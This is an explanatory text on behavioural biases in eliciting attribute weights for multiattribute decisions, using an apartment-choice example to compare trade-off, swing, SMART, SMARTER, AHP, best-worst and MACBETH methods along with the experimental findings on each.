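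Suppose apartment A rents for €1,000 and is 9 km from work. The analyst asks what rent would make an apartment 12 km from work as good as A, and also what commute would make an €840 apartment as good as A. If the decision maker really finds an €840 apartment 12 km from work as good as A, the right answers are €840 and 12 km. The table shows how two people with that preference might answer on four occasions.

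| | Answers in rent | Answers in commute |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | €820, €860, €830, €850 | 11.5 km, 12.5 km, 12.2 km, 11.8 km |
| Systematic shift | €870 each time | 11 km each time |

The person with random errors gives slightly different answers each time, but they average €840 and 12 km, which are consistent with each other. The person with the systematic shift gives the same two answers every time, but they contradict each other. In the first, a rent cut of €130 makes up for 3 km, which values a kilometre at about €43 a month. In the second, a cut of €160 makes up for 2 km, which values it at €80.

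Real answers usually contain both kinds of error. Asking again and averaging reduces random error, as long as the decision maker doesn't just remember what she said last time. It doesn't reduce a shift, which the analyst can find only by asking in a different way.

### Four methods on the same problem

The best-known comparison of methods comes from Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. They had 200 people weight attributes for evaluating nuclear waste repository sites in the United States, using four methods:

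- In the ratio method, people give each attribute points relative to the least important one.
- In the swing method, they give 100 points to the full improvement they want most and fewer points to the others.
- In the trade-off method, they answer matching questions.
- In the pricing-out method, they say how much money each improvement is worth.

The researchers judged the methods by three standards. Internal consistency meant that a person's ranking of the attributes agreed with her numerical answers under the same method. Convergent validity meant that different methods gave similar weights. External validity meant that the weights agreed with those of managers at the US Department of Energy.

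The trade-off method had the worst internal consistency. The ratio and swing methods were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with other methods, but their weights didn't match the managers' well enough for the researchers to trust them. Pricing out came closest to the managers' weights. However, *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) reports that the weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from any other method, while the ratio and swing methods had the highest correlation.

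The consistency test is probably easier to pass when people assign points than when they answer matching questions. Someone who has just ranked rent first will naturally give it the most points. In a matching question, she names a rent or a distance and can't easily see what weight the analyst will compute from it.

The external standard has weaknesses too. The managers' preferences may have differed from those of the 200 participants, in which case a perfect method would have shown a difference between the two groups. And if the managers' weights came from trade-offs against money, the comparison favored pricing out.

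Later papers often quote an inconsistency rate of about two thirds for the trade-off method in this study. This does not mean that two thirds of the answers were wrong, because even a low error rate per pair can leave most people with at least one inconsistency. Suppose people weight five attributes, which form ten pairs, and each pair has a 10% chance of coming out in a different order from the person's ranking. If the chances are independent, about 65% of people will have at least one inconsistency, although 90% of the pairs are in the right order.

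Borcherding and colleagues advised analysts to improve the consistency of the trade-off method through careful interviews and to use it together with pricing out.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen ran an internet experiment without an interviewer, in which 407 people, mostly students, compared three jobs of their own choosing on two to five attributes. For the trade-off method, participants matched every pair of attributes and received no feedback on contradictions. The researchers scored consistency from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the answers leave the weights completely open). The average score was 0.15 with three attributes, 0.22 with four and 0.29 with five.

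Part of this increase may be arithmetic. Three attributes need only two matching answers but form three pairs, so one answer can conflict with the rest. Five attributes need four answers but form ten pairs, so six can conflict. People can therefore contradict themselves more often even if they answer each question just as carefully.

The researchers checked the trade-off answers of 373 people. The 36 who were perfectly consistent had all said that every attribute was equally important. Some of them may really have thought so, but giving the same answer to every question is also the easiest way to be consistent. Another 35 people gave an answer that implied a weight of zero, for example by judging that the best salary with the worst career prospects was no better than the worst of both.

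### The attribute used for the answer

The person with the systematic shift gives more weight to whichever attribute she answers in. When she names a rent, a fairly small rent cut seems enough to make up for the longer commute, and when she names a distance, a fairly small increase in distance seems enough to cancel out the lower rent. Psychologists call this scale compatibility. Delquié (1993), in *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes*, found it in direct trade-offs even after controlling for how the questions framed the options. The rate at which people traded one attribute for the other depended on which one they answered in.

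Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes an experiment he ran with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% took the earlier payment. When they named the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each, 75% put a higher price on the later one. More than half chose the earlier payment but priced the later one higher, mainly because they priced the later payment too highly compared with their choices. Because they were naming prices in dollars, they gave more weight to the dollar amounts and less to the delay.

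Gambles allow a stronger test of scale compatibility because the experimenter can change the prize. If people overprice money prizes because both the prize and the answer are in dollars, the effect should weaken when the prize is a dinner or a week's cinema pass. Preference reversals did fall with such prizes, from 41% to 24%. Scale compatibility therefore explains a large part of the reversals, but something else must explain the rest.

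Slovic gives two reasons for the effect. Translating a delay or a distance into money takes mental work, which adds errors and can weaken the influence of the delay or distance on the answer. Answering in money also draws attention to the amounts of money in the question. In a computer-based experiment by Schkade and Johnson, people who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when they priced gambles than when they chose between them.

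### Why choosing and matching disagree

Choices are also biased, so an analyst can't avoid the problem by asking only for choices instead of answers in euros or kilometres. In experiments that Slovic published in 1975, people matched pairs of options until they were equally good, and chose between the matched options in a later session. The options included typists who differed in speed and accuracy, and baseball players who differed in batting average and home runs. The choices should have split about evenly, but people tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute.

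Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, named this the prominence effect. In one of their problems, one road safety programme would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 casualties, and another would cost $12 million and leave 570. When asked to choose, 67% of people chose the programme with fewer casualties. Other people saw the same problem with one cost missing, and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties. Someone who answered $40 million for that programme, for example, implied that it was worse than the other at $55 million.

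The gap is very large, but prominence may not explain all of it. The people who filled in the missing figure answered in money, so scale compatibility would also have led them to favour the cheaper programme.

One explanation for prominence is that when a choice is hard, people look for a rule that is easy to apply and justify, such as "casualties matter most". Such a rule doesn't help with a matching question, where they have to consider how much each difference is worth.

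In the apartment example, the way the analyst finds an indifference value can therefore affect the weights. If rent is the decision maker's most important attribute, a search by choices will tend to give it more weight than a matching question does. She might switch to A when the rent of the 12 km apartment passes €870, although she would have answered €840 to a matching question.

### Losses and gains

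People also weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. They judge losses and gains from a reference point, often what they have now. In a matching question, the decision maker may treat the fully described apartment as her current one and the other as a move from it.

An experiment by Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, shows how large the resulting contradictions can be. He asked 53 people about buying a CD player:

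- They could buy it for $90 at a shop an hour and a half away. How much would they pay to buy it half an hour away instead? The average answer valued an hour of travel at $15.68, so they would pay about $106.
- They could buy it for $110 at a shop half an hour away. How far would they travel to get it for $90? The average answer valued an hour at $39.56, so they would accept a trip of about one hour.

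According to the first answer, $90 at the distant shop is as good as $106 at the near one, and therefore better than $110 there. According to the second, $110 at the near shop is as good as $90 with a one-hour trip, and therefore better than $90 with a trip of an hour and a half. Both can't be true. (A sentence in Baron's text reports the difference the other way round, but all four pairs of figures in his table run in this direction.)

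In both cases, people were willing to give up too little money or time. Loss aversion predicts this, but so does scale compatibility, because people answered in units of the attribute they were giving up.

Bleichrodt and Pinto (2002), in *Loss Aversion and Scale Compatibility in Two-Attribute Trade-Offs*, found a way to separate the two. Their method starts from one matching answer, then leaves a different level blank and checks whether people reproduce the original number. In the apartment example, the decision maker has matched €840 and 12 km (the far apartment) to €1,000 and 9 km (the near one) by naming the €840. The analyst can now hide any of the other three numbers:

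| Level left blank | Consistent answer | Loss aversion predicts | Scale compatibility predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of the near apartment | €1,000 | Less than €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Commute of the far apartment | 12 km | 12 km | Less than 12 km |
| Commute of the near apartment | 9 km | Less than 9 km | More than 9 km |

If the near apartment's rent is blank, she answers in rent again, so scale compatibility has the same effect as before. But she now starts from the far apartment and has to give up money for a shorter commute, so loss aversion makes her offer less. If the far apartment's commute is blank, her starting point is the same as in the original question and only the unit of her answer changes. If the near apartment's commute is blank, both the starting point and the unit change, and the two effects work against each other.

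Bleichrodt and Pinto interviewed 51 economics students twice, two weeks apart, about trade-offs between health and length of life. They avoided a design that would encourage contradictions. Both effects were statistically significant, but their size varied from one trade-off to another. Loss aversion had less effect when the lives were longer. Most students did not show either effect consistently.

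An analyst therefore can't correct the answers by a fixed percentage. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger. Delquié's 1993 results pointed to scale compatibility, while those of Bateman and colleagues (1997) pointed to loss aversion. In both cases, the stronger effect was the one the researchers had set out to study. Bleichrodt and Pinto see the variation as somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that analysts can find trade-offs in which both effects are small.

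### What a correct answer would be

So far, this account has assumed that the decision maker already has a preference, which some questions distort. Slovic opens his article with a passage by Tversky and Richard Thaler that questions this assumption by describing three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. Preferences could similarly be like body temperature, which people report with some error. The second calls pitches as they are, and preferences could be like the multiplication table, which people simply know. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them, and people could likewise construct their preferences while answering. Slovic thinks the evidence fits this last view best.

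On that view, €840 and €870 can both be honest answers to different questions, because the person had no number in mind before being asked. The strongest evidence is that the contradictions were hard to eliminate. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the early findings on gambles. They listed 13 objections and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals remained even when economists ran the experiment with real incentives. Later experiments eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But that result fits either view, since the participants may have discovered what they wanted or just learned how to avoid losing money.

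However, the wording of a question can shape preferences only so far. No wording is likely to make the decision maker prefer a €1,500 apartment 15 km from work over A. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, the five methods produced different weights, but all five put the same job first for 69% of people. A person's preferences can be definite enough to pick an apartment even when they are too vague to determine an exchange rate between rent and commuting.

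Some decision analysts accept that people construct their preferences but argue that they can do it well or badly. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed a "building code" for preferences, by analogy with the rules for building houses. A decision maker has a better basis for her weights if she considers both attributes, knows their ranges and sees what her answers imply than if she gives the first number that occurs to her.

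If there is nothing to compare a construction with, consistency alone is a poor standard for judging whether it is better than another, as the 36 people who gave every attribute the same weight show. Under the more demanding standard that Carlson and Bond suggest, the answers should stay the same if the analyst changes something that doesn't affect how good the options are.

They tested this with 68 students choosing between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one. The pages showed either dollar bills or clouds. Of the students who saw dollar bills, 47% chose the cheaper backpack, compared with 11% of those who saw clouds. Other students first read about the materials, padding and other features that backpacks can have, without learning anything about the two on offer. In this group, dollar bills did not increase the share choosing the cheaper backpack, which was 7%. Carlson and Bond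 think that reading the list led people to form opinions such as "I like nylon", which kept the pictures from influencing their choices.

That is a useful result, but the list may have shaped the opinions. Students read in it that thicker padding stops the bag's contents from jabbing them, which is an argument for the comfortable backpack. A method can make answers stable by steering everyone the same way. Carlson and Bond's fourth experiment partly addresses this objection, because people wrote their own lists of features and the results were similar.

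As a working standard, an analyst can reasonably accept an answer if the decision maker would still give it when the question is asked in another form, and would keep it after seeing what it implies for her other answers. Two careful people could give different numbers that meet this standard, and so could one person on two different days. If her numbers put different apartments first, the analyst should tell her that her preferences don't determine which one to choose.

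### Changing the question

In *Bi-Matching*, Delquié (1997) tried to remove scale compatibility by having people adjust both attributes at once. To match A, the analyst could start with an apartment that has a rent of €900 and a commute of 13.5 km, then lower the rent by €20 and the commute by half a kilometre at each step. After three steps, at €840 and 12 km, the decision maker says the apartment is as good as A. Her answer uses both attributes, so neither should gain weight relative to the other.

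In four experiments with gambles and riskless options, bi-matching produced trade-offs that fell between those from matching on the more important attribute and those from matching on the less important one, but closer to the former. It also seemed to reduce random error compared with ordinary matching. The reduction in error is the better argument for bi-matching, since an intermediate answer isn't necessarily more accurate. People still gave more weight to the more important attribute when choosing than when bi-matching, so the prominence effect doesn't depend on people answering in terms of the less important attribute.

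The analyst can also keep ordinary matching questions and ask them in both directions. But reversing the attribute alone isn't enough. Suppose a kilometre is truly worth €53 a month to the decision maker, that the attribute she answers in counts for 20% more, and that losses count for 10% more than gains. Her four possible answers about the near and far apartments then imply these exchange rates:

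| Level left blank | Implied value of a kilometre |
|---|---|
| Rent of the far apartment | €49 |
| Commute of the far apartment | €70 |
| Rent of the near apartment | €40 |
| Commute of the near apartment | €58 |

If the analyst asks only for the far apartment's rent and commute, the average is €59 (using the geometric mean, the right average for ratios). Scale compatibility cancels out, but loss aversion does not, because both questions start from the near apartment. The average of all four answers is €53, as it should be. Asking only for the far apartment's rent and the near apartment's commute would give the same average, because both effects reverse between those two questions.

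Bleichrodt and Pinto found that neither effect has a constant size, so real answers won't cancel so neatly. Asking both ways is still useful because it shows how far apart the answers are. If C ranks first whether a kilometre is worth €40 or €70, the analyst can stop asking.

The best–worst trade-off method also works from two directions, and Sun and colleagues found that its combined weights were mostly intermediate. But its two sets of questions cover different pairs of attributes, apart from the comparison of the top and bottom ones. Because the questions don't repeat the same trade-off in reverse, the method isn't a direct remedy for either effect.

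### Showing people their contradictions

Keeney and Raiffa's simpler remedy was to point out the conflict and ask the decision maker to reconsider. They argued that people are usually less sure of some answers than of others, and can therefore reach a consistent set by revising the doubtful ones, without giving up anything they feel strongly about. They admitted that this approach fails when someone's firm views contradict one another.

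Baron gave 58 participants six groups of three health conditions, each with a mild, a moderate, and a severe condition, and asked them to compare every pair within a group. If the mild condition is half as bad as the moderate one, and the moderate one is half as bad as the severe one, then the mild condition must be a quarter as bad as the severe one. People typically give too high a number when they compare the mild condition with the severe one directly. They have the same trouble with amounts in general. In a survey Baron cites, people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000.

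Participants first made each comparison on a separate screen. They then answered again with all three comparisons and their earlier answers in view. For half of these repeats, the screen also showed a suggested set of consistent numbers, which they could ignore. For some questions, participants directly rated how bad one condition was compared with another. For others, they gave the number of days with one condition that were as bad as 100 days with a milder one. The table converts Baron's logarithmic measures into factors, so 1 means no error. "Gap" is the typical disagreement in either direction, and "shift" is how far the mild-to-severe comparison was too high on average.

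| | Gap, days | Shift, days | Gap, ratings | Shift, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Repeated together | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Repeated with suggestions | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Most of the improvement also appeared on the screens without suggestions. Baron can't say whether it came from seeing the three comparisons together or from answering a second time. The two kinds of screen came in random order, so suggestions on earlier screens may also have helped. On the screens with suggestions, the remaining shift was about half as large, but gaps of 1.4 and 1.5 were left. People evidently didn't just copy the numbers on the screen, or the gaps would have disappeared.

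The same calculation works for the decision maker's conflicting answers of €1,000, €1,230 and 12 km. The second answer gives the shops twice the weight, relative to rent, that the other two imply. Baron's formula spreads this factor of 2 equally over the three ratios between the weights by taking its cube root, 1.26. The analyst would suggest €891, €1,286 and 11.2 km. These answers give the same weights as the logarithmic fit for the best–worst trade-off method, but here the decision maker can accept the answers or change any of them.

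However, a suggested number could act as an anchor. In another experiment, Baron avoided this by showing 63 people only whether each answer was too high or too low compared with the other two. They had to keep adjusting until the answers agreed, but could choose which ones to change.

The answers in this experiment could also be compared with a correct value of 0.5, because a 50% chance of a side effect, or half as many weeks with it, should count half as much as the full amount. People's answers averaged 0.526 before the adjustment and 0.505 afterwards. The original error was small, but the adjustment moved the answers closer to the correct value as well as to one another. Baron also cites earlier work in which people raised no serious objections to consistency checks, and in which different methods of valuing health agreed better after people had made their answers within each method consistent.

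### Whether training helps

Training and practice seem to make answers more consistent, and there is a little evidence that they also make them more accurate. Anderson and Clemen (2013), in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, propose a three-step procedure. In the training step, the analyst gives the decision maker a set of values and asks her to apply them to tasks unrelated to her own decision, so she can learn how a trade-off question works without also having to work out what she wants. She then practises on a familiar decision before turning to the real one.

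The analyst might first ask someone about to rent an apartment to answer for an imaginary buyer who values each kilometre at €50, so that her answers can be right or wrong. She could then practise on something she buys often, such as groceries, before answering questions about rent and commuting.

Anderson and Clemen tried the procedure with two managers of oyster habitats, whose final weights appeared to be free of the prominence effect. This shows that busy professionals can complete the procedure, but two people are too few to show that it works, and these two might not have shown the effect even without training.

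The better evidence that preparation helps comes from a 1980 study by Wright and Kriewall, which Carlson and Bond describe. High school seniors answered a survey about colleges, and the researchers used the answers to predict where each student would apply. Before the survey, some students saw a list of college features and sample profiles, thought about their preferences and made a practice choice. Their answers predicted their applications better than the other students' answers predicted theirs. Applications also depend on grades, money and parents, so they are an imperfect measure of what a student wants. But they are real decisions made outside the survey, and students can't improve the predictions just by making their answers consistent with one another.

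## Asking simpler questions about weights

Preparing people for trade-off questions adds work to an assessment that is already long. Most methods for reducing the decision maker's work use easier questions instead. They keep the additive value function and the single-attribute scores, and change only how the analyst finds the weights. The three apartments therefore keep their scores from midvalue splitting, and any change in their totals comes from the weights.

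### Giving points to improvements

Swing weighting starts from the worst apartment the ranges allow. In Morton's version, a fairy godmother offers a house buyer several improvements and asks which one to grant first. For the apartments, the analyst could say:

> "Imagine an apartment that costs €1,500, is 15 km from work and 500 m from the shops. You can improve one of these to its best level. Which would you choose? Give that improvement 100 points. How many points would you give to improving each of the other two?"

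Suppose the decision maker gives 100 points to rent, 60 to the commute and 40 to the shops. The analyst divides each number by the total of 200 and gets the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 used earlier, which put C well ahead.

After the ranking, swing weighting needs n − 1 ratings for n attributes, as many answers as the trade-off procedure. Each answer takes less effort, because the decision maker doesn't have to find a rent that makes two apartments equally good. The analyst can also compute the weights without knowing how the decision maker values a rent of €1,000, so an error in that midvalue can't distort them.

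One drawback is that the points express strength of preference. Sixty points for the commute means she likes that improvement 0.6 times as much as the one in rent. Anyone who shares Machina's doubts about such comparisons will find this number harder to interpret than an indifference value of €1,000.

The other cost is that her ratings can't contradict each other. Liang and colleagues consider this a serious shortcoming of swing weighting. However, the analyst can add a check that needs no numbers. Her 60 and 40 points add up to 100, so she should be indifferent between these two apartments:

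- €600, 15 km from work, 500 m from the shops
- €1,500, 5 km from work, 100 m from the shops

If she clearly prefers the first, she has given the commute and the shops too many points combined. Her answers in the trade-off procedure imply that she would prefer it, since they gave rent 4/7 of the total weight.

The Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, or SMART, starts with the least important attribute. In *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, Edwards (1976) has people rank the attributes by importance and give the lowest one 10 points. They then work up the list, assigning points and checking the ratios, so an attribute with 80 points should be four times as important as one with 20. If the decision maker gives 10 points to the shops, 20 to the commute and 40 to rent, her weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the same as in the trade-off procedure.

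Edwards designed the technique for busy officials and wanted to avoid questions about imaginary options. In his experience, such questions bored untrained people until they rejected the whole process or accepted whatever answers the sequence of questions suggested. He was also content with straight-line scores, which would make the midvalue questions unnecessary. He advised leaving out the less important attributes, because he thought eight were plenty and fifteen too many.

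The weak point of Edwards's procedure is that people rate importance in step 6, before they set the plausible range of each attribute in step 8. He knew that a weight has to fit the scale it multiplies, and he wrote that people usually need careful instruction to understand this. Edwards and Barron (1994) later revised the technique in *SMARTS and SMARTER* to tie importance to the ranges. The added S in SMARTS stands for swings.

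### Using only the ranking

With SMARTER, the analyst goes further and asks only for the ranking. The decision maker says that the full improvement in rent is worth most to her, followed by the full improvement in the commute and then in the shops. The analyst then uses the average of all the sets of weights that fit this order.

With three attributes, the possible weights form a triangle. Its corners are the most extreme weights that don't break the ranking:

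- All the weight on rent: (1, 0, 0)
- Rent and commute equal, nothing on the shops: (1/2, 1/2, 0)
- All three equal: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

The centre of the triangle is the average of its corners. The rent weight is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.611. The commute weight is (0 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.278, and the shops weight is (0 + 0 + 1/3)/3, or 0.111. Decision analysts call these rank-order centroid weights. For n attributes, the attribute in position k gets

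w_k = (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n) / n

The apartments score 0.44 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.54 for C. C leads by only 0.01, and her ranking isn't enough to determine which apartment is best, because weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have the same order and put B ahead by 0.10.

Ranking has the advantage of being a judgement that Larichev considered people able to make reliably, but it doesn't show how large the gaps between the weights are. With three attributes, the formula always makes the top weight 5.5 times the bottom one, so a decision maker who finds the three improvements almost equally valuable gets the same weights as one who cares about little except rent.

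### Comparing attributes in pairs

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the analyst asks which attribute in each pair is more important and by how much. The decision maker answers on a scale from 1 to 9, where each odd number has a verbal label. In the wording that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen used, 3 means slightly more important, 5 strongly more important and 9 extremely more important.

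Suppose she says that rent is slightly more important than the commute, the commute is slightly more important than the shops, and rent is strongly more important than the shops. The analyst enters these answers as 3, 3 and 5. To be consistent with the first two, the last should have been 3 times 3, or 9, so the analyst can see a contradiction that swing weighting would have missed.

The usual calculation takes the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. With three attributes, this amounts to multiplying each attribute's ratios to all three attributes, itself included, and taking the cube root:

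- Rent: ∛(1 × 3 × 5) = 2.47
- Commute: ∛(1/3 × 1 × 3) = 1
- Shops: ∛(1/5 × 1/3 × 1) = 0.41

Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. B now comes first with 0.54, ahead of C with 0.52.

That result depends heavily on the numbers assigned to the words. Ahti Salo and Hämäläinen proposed a "balanced" scale on which "slightly" means 1.5 times as important and "strongly" means 2.33 times. With only two attributes, each step on this scale raises the larger weight by 0.05, whereas steps on the usual scale are very uneven. On the balanced scale, the same three verbal answers give weights of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21, and C wins by 0.64 to 0.44. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which the balanced scale made the results more accurate and the comparisons more consistent.

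Morton mentions that decision analysts also criticize the analytic hierarchy process because it can cause rank reversals, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of two others even though those two are unchanged.

Comparing every pair of n attributes takes n(n − 1)/2 answers, or 45 for ten attributes. Rezaei (2026) reviews his own shorter alternative in *Best-Worst Method*. The decision maker picks the most and least important attributes. She then uses the same scale from 1 to 9 to compare the most important attribute with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important. This takes 2n − 3 answers, as in the best–worst trade-off method.

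With three attributes, the two methods ask for the same three comparisons, so only the calculation differs. In the most widely used version of the best–worst method, the analyst looks for the weights that make the largest of these three errors as small as possible:

- |w_rent − 3 × w_commute|
- |w_rent − 5 × w_shops|
- |w_commute − 3 × w_shops|

The solution is 0.64, 0.24 and 0.11, with each error equal to 0.09. B again leads C by 0.54 to 0.52.

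Rezaei recommends comparing the most and least important attributes first. In the analytic hierarchy process, someone may give an early pair the maximum score of 9, then meet a pair that is even further apart in importance and have to revise the earlier score. Starting with the largest gap avoids this.

In Rezaei's 2015 experiment, the best–worst method produced more consistent answers than the analytic hierarchy process. But it also requires fewer comparisons, so people have fewer chances to contradict themselves. The method doesn't explicitly use the attributes' ranges, but the best–worst trade-off method does.

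### Answering in words

MACBETH avoids numerical answers altogether. The decision maker says whether the difference between two things is very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme, or says that there is none. The analyst can use this to score the levels of one attribute or to weight the attributes. For the weights, she judges the full improvements, both against each other and against no improvement at all. She might say:

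- Extreme: rent over no improvement
- Very strong: rent over shops
- Strong: rent over commute, and commute over no improvement
- Moderate: commute over shops, and shops over no improvement

A computer program then uses linear programming to look for a way to assign points so that stronger words correspond to larger gaps. It also flags contradictions and suggests how to resolve them. For example, it would flag her answers if she strongly preferred one improvement to a second, and the second to a third, but only weakly preferred the first to the third.

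Three attributes have six such pairs and ten attributes have 55. The decision maker can leave some of them blank, as Morton's example does.

If stronger words only have to mean larger gaps, her six answers fit quite different sets of weights, such as 100, 55 and 35 points or 100, 45 and 5 points. C leads B by 0.61 to 0.47 with the first set, but B leads C by 0.58 to 0.50 with the second. If the analyst reports only the set that the program chose, she may never learn that her own answers allow either option to win.

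The table compares the methods. The number of answers excludes the initial ranking and the scoring of levels. For MACBETH, the number given is the maximum.

| Method | Answers, 3 attributes | Answers, 10 attributes | Weights in the example | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off procedure | 2 | 9 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Swing | 2 | 9 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| SMART | 2 | 9 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
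| SMARTER | 0 | 0 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Analytic hierarchy process | 3 | 45 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Best–worst method | 3 | 17 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| MACBETH | 6 | 55 | Several sets fit | – | – |

The answers in the example are invented, so the table can't show which method is most accurate. Experiments have tested several of the weaknesses directly.

### Insensitivity to the range

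If an attribute's range doubles, its weight relative to the other attributes should also double, at least when scores are linear functions of the attributes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, were among the first to test whether importance ratings change in this way. According to Monat, they found that the range had almost no effect on the ratings.

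Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured how well people adjust their weights when attribute ranges change. Their index is 1 if people adjust exactly as the theory requires and 0 if they don't adjust at all. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. People who rated importance directly did worse than people whose weights the researchers inferred from judgements of whole options.

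Gregory Fischer compared importance ratings, swing weighting and trade-off questions in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). As Baron describes the task, people considered jobs with starting salaries from $25,000 to $35,000. Vacation ranged from 10 to 20 days in some questions and from 5 to 25 in others. When people rated importance, doubling the range of vacation days did not raise the weight they gave to vacation. The index was 0.12 for importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions.

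According to Fischer, the more a question makes people compare a change on one attribute with a change on another, the more they take the range into account. Matching questions require this comparison, but importance ratings hardly do. Baron reports that he and Joshua Greene reduced the problem further by letting people name both changes. For example, people gave an amount of tax and a percentage cut in land purchases for national parks that they considered equivalent.

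In Monat's example of the three cars, an index of 0.62 would lower the weight on price only to 0.51, far above the correct 0.18. The Cavalier then scores 5.1 and the Accord 4.9, so the buyer still gives up a better car to save $200.

Monat concludes that analysts should stop asking people to adjust and should use wide, fixed scales with ordinary importance ratings. For example, if televisions priced at $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200 are scored only against each other, the cheapest gets 10 points and the most expensive gets 0. On a fixed scale from $4,000, which the buyer considers an excellent price, to $6,000, which the buyer considers terrible, those two televisions get 4.8 and 4.0, reflecting the small difference in price.

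This removes the exaggeration, but the weights are right only if people have the same wide range in mind when they rate importance. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results give little support for that assumption, because weights based on a range that people found intuitive were no better than weights based on other ranges.

The choice of question can affect large decisions. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* describes a study of western Maryland that used two sets of weights, one from trade-offs and one from ratings between 0 and 10. The two sets led to very different locations for the plants.

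### Splitting an attribute

Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives described by three to six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to objectives described in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though less with those that infer weights from judgements of whole options. The researchers attribute the effect to people noticing and remembering what is listed explicitly.

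In the apartment example, suppose the analyst replaces the commute with two attributes, travel time and number of changes. Using SMART, the decision maker had given 20 points to the commute, 40 to rent and 10 to the shops. If she now gives 15 points to each of the two new attributes, the commute's share of the total weight rises from 0.29 to 0.38, although the journey is the same.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. With three attributes, the commute starts at 1/3. After the split, it accounts for two of the four attributes and starts at 1/2. If its true weight is 2/7 and the decision maker adjusts 70% of the way there, it ends up at 0.30 before the split and 0.35 after. They use a model of this kind to estimate the bias and correct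 for it.

But the evidence for this bias comes mostly from averages. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averaging many people's weights makes them more equal, so a group can show a pattern that few of its members share. They also say that weights based only on a ranking can easily produce biases by themselves.

Under SMARTER, splitting the commute into travel time and changes can raise or lower its total weight. If the decision maker ranks the two parts second and third, ahead of the shops, they get weights of 0.27 and 0.15, and the commute's total rises from 0.28 to 0.42. If she ranks both parts below the shops, their total falls to 0.21. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* also found in an experiment that splitting an attribute can lower its weight. The paper's explanation is that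 the points people assign mostly reflect the order of the attributes, and only partly how strongly they feel about each one.

An analyst can easily test for this by asking for points before and after a split. If the points for the parts don't add up to the original number, the decision maker can decide which answer she trusts more.

### Starting at 10 or at 100

SMART and swing weighting use the same arithmetic, but SMART starts from 10 points and swing weighting from 100. People who adjust too little from the starting number will therefore give different weights under the two methods. In an experiment by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, one participant gave three attributes 40, 20 and 10 points in SMART, and 100, 90 and 70 in swing weighting. The top attribute's weight was 0.57 in SMART and 0.38 in swing weighting.

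Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, studied this with 146 people at universities in Tehran who already knew such methods. Each participant weighted cost, time, pollution and comfort for a choice between metro, taxi and two kinds of bus, using SMART, swing weighting and the best–worst method in random order. The table gives the average weights for the 84 people who chose the same top and bottom attributes with all three methods.

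| | SMART | Swing | Best–worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.425 | 0.367 | 0.555 |
| Second | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.144 |
| Least important | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.061 |

Swing weighting produced the most even weights. Few people gave any attribute a low score when the scale started at 100, so even the least important attribute received a substantial share of the weight. The same people were judging the same trip, so this is good evidence that the starting point affects the weights.

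Because the best–worst method gives the most spread-out weights, Rezaei and colleagues also conclude that it is less biased, but this is much less certain. They argue that both point methods make weights too even, citing an earlier experiment by Rezaei in which people judged quantities shown in graphs and the right answers were known. But they acknowledge that nobody knows the true weights for the trip across Tehran, so the best–worst method may spread the weights too far.

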